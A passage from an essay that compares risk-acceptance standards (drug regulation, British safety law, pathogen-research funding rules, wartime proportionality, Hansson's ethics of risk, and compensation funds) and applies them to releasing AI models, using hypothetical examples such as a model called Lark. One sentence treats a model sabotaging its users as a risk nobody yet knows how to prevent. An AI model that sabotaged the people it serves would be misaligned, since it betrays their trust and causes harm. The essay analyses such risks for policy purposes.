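Most of a drug's side effects fall on the patient, who hopes to benefit and can refuse the drug, while the victims of a terrorist who uses an AI model have no such hope or choice. The FDA does sometimes consider misuse. In 2017 it asked the maker of the opioid painkiller Opana ER to stop selling it because people were injecting it, which had contributed to an HIV outbreak, but by then the harm was visible. A trial of a few thousand people could not reveal a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster, and an AI developer may update its model several times before a drug-style trial would finish.

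### As far as reasonably practicable

British employers must protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable" under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The Court of Appeal had already interpreted that phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after a miner died when the unsupported side of an underground road collapsed. It ruled that an employer can leave out a precaution only if the employer proves that its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

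Lark's second safeguard, the doctors' review, costs $40 million and prevents $15 million in losses. The developer can skip it under Hand's formula but may have to pay for it under the British rule, because the cost is only about 2.7 times the benefit and a court might not consider that grossly disproportionate. The law sets no fixed ratio, but inspectors expect a higher ratio where the danger is greater. The developer of the hospital model would also have to wait a week for its filter, because the delay costs far less than it saves.

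Britain's Health and Safety Executive adds an upper limit. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. Lark's grid failure has a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is half that limit, but it would kill a million people. If the tolerable chance falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for a million deaths is 1 in 100 million a year, and Lark's risk is 10,000 times too high. The Executive did not design its figure for disasters of this size, and many people would want the limit to fall faster than that.

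The British approach fits AI best where engineers know what good practice is. An inspector can tell a mining company how to support a tunnel because miners have been doing it for centuries. Nobody has comparable experience of stopping a model from sabotaging its users, so a developer could honestly claim that it had done everything practicable and still leave a very large risk. Only the upper limit on risk would then stop the release, and applying that limit would depend on an estimate that nobody can check.

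### Research on dangerous pathogens

Some virologists make viruses more dangerous in order to learn how a pandemic might begin. Their work resembles AI development in that it may help to prevent the disaster it could also cause. In December 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted eight criteria for deciding whether to fund such research:

- Independent experts have judged the research scientifically sound.
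- The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
- The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
- No safer method would answer the same question equally well.
- The researchers and their institution can do the work safely and respond quickly to an accident.
- They are expected to share the results responsibly.
- The funding arrangement allows continuing oversight.
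- The research is ethically justifiable.

The fourth criterion would be the hardest for an AI developer to meet. The developer would have to show that a restricted release, a less capable model or a few more months of work on safeguards could not provide the same benefits. Anthropic might have met this criterion with Project Glasswing, but a general release of the unfiltered model that spring would not have met it.

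In 2024 the White House issued a broader policy to replace these criteria. The new policy still required institutions to assess risks and benefits, and to submit the most dangerous projects for government review. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

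The government had this power mainly because it funded the research. The 2017 criteria did not cover private laboratories that used their own money, and AI companies raise their money from investors and customers. A company that releases a model also intends people outside to have it, while a laboratory can keep its virus contained if nothing goes wrong.

### Proportionality in war

The law of war permits some attacks that commanders know will kill civilians. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Commanders must also take feasible precautions and, if they can choose between targets that offer a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least.

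The requirement that an advantage be "concrete and direct" would exclude much of Anthropic's case for accepting catastrophic risk. A commander can count the destruction of a bridge that the enemy is about to cross as an advantage, but not a vague hope that winning will give his country more influence over the peace. Anthropic's argument that releasing models keeps it in a position to do good later is closer to that hope, though better diagnoses for a hospital's patients would count as a concrete and direct benefit.

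In most other ways, the law of war is a poor model for AI developers. It lets commanders judge proportionality themselves because they must often decide quickly and cannot ask the enemy's civilians for permission. A developer can usually take another month, consult outsiders and publish its reasons. The law of war is also meant to limit the damage from wars it cannot prevent, which would be too low a standard for selling software.

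### Hansson on risks to other people

Civilians in a war zone do not agree to the risk and usually gain nothing from the attack. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks conventional risk analysis neglects such people, because it adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who gets which. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from the principle that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. The right can't be absolute, because then nobody could drive a car or light a fire. Hansson suggests that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Drivers, for instance, endanger one another, but each gains from being able to drive.

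The developer of the hospital model expects it to save 200 lives a year and cause 20 deaths from chemical attacks. Suppose 100 million people live near hospitals that use the model, another 100 million live in areas where no hospital uses it, and an attack is equally likely in either place.

| | Yearly chance that the model saves a person | Yearly chance that it leads to their death |
|---|---|---|
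| People near these hospitals | 2 in a million | 0.1 in a million |
| Everyone else | 0 | 0.1 in a million |

The model passes a simple cost-benefit test, but Hansson would ask how it benefits the second group. The developer could give the model to that group's hospitals too, or the group might gain in some other way, such as from medicines that the first group's hospitals help to discover. If the second group gains nothing, the 180 lives that the model saves on balance do not justify the risk to its members.

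In later work, Hansson and Hélène Hermansson distinguish the people exposed to a risk from those who benefit and those who decide. They recommend asking whether those at risk have the relevant information and a say in the decision, and whether the decision-maker profits from other people's exposure. For nearly every AI release, the decision-maker does profit. The women whose photographs Grok altered had no say in the decision, received no warning and did not benefit.

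Hansson's criterion is hard to apply to a technology that affects everybody. Almost anyone might gain from AI research eventually, so a developer could claim that its releases work to everyone's advantage without showing how. If each person had to gain from each release, a single person who did not could block a model that helped millions. Hansson avoids this by judging a whole system of risk-taking, but he then needs a way to decide whether the system is fair, and people disagree about that as much as they do about the risks.

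### How the tests compare

| Test | Who decides | Who has to prove the case | Must safer alternatives be tried? | Are victims compensated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Developer, under the AI Office's supervision | Developer | Yes, until the risk is acceptable | No |
| SB 53 | Developer | State, if it alleges a violation | No | No |
| EU ban on sexual images | Lawmakers; authorities and courts apply it | Mainly the authorities | Reasonable safeguards for general tools | Not by the ban itself |
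| Negligence | Judge or jury, after the harm | Victim | Only if worth the cost | Yes, if they win |
| Defective design | Judge or jury, after the harm | Victim; in California, partly the manufacturer | A reasonable alternative often decides the case | Yes, if they win |
| Medicines | Regulator | Manufacturer | Regulator considers other treatments | Mostly through lawsuits |
| British safety law | Employer, then inspectors and courts | Employer | Yes, unless grossly disproportionate | Through separate claims |
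| Pathogen research (2017) | Government funder | Researchers and their institution | Yes, if equally effective | No |
| War | Commander | Prosecutor, after the attack | Feasible precautions | Not for lawful attacks |
| Hansson | People at risk should have a say | Whoever imposes the risk | Yes, if they would make the risk fairer | It can help to make the risk fair |

A society can permit a risk and still compensate the people harmed by it. American vaccine manufacturers pay into a fund through a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. People with certain injuries can claim from the fund without proving that anyone was careless or that the vaccine should not have been sold.

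Lark's developer could set up a similar fund for the 600 people Lark still injures each year despite reasonable care. At $50,000 each, their losses come to $30 million, or 60 cents a year for each of its 50 million users. The fund would be harder to run than the vaccine programme, because it is easier to find out who had an injection than whose illness got worse because of a chatbot's advice. It could compensate for little of the harm from the grid failure, since no plausible fee would raise $10 trillion and many of the people entitled to the money would be dead.
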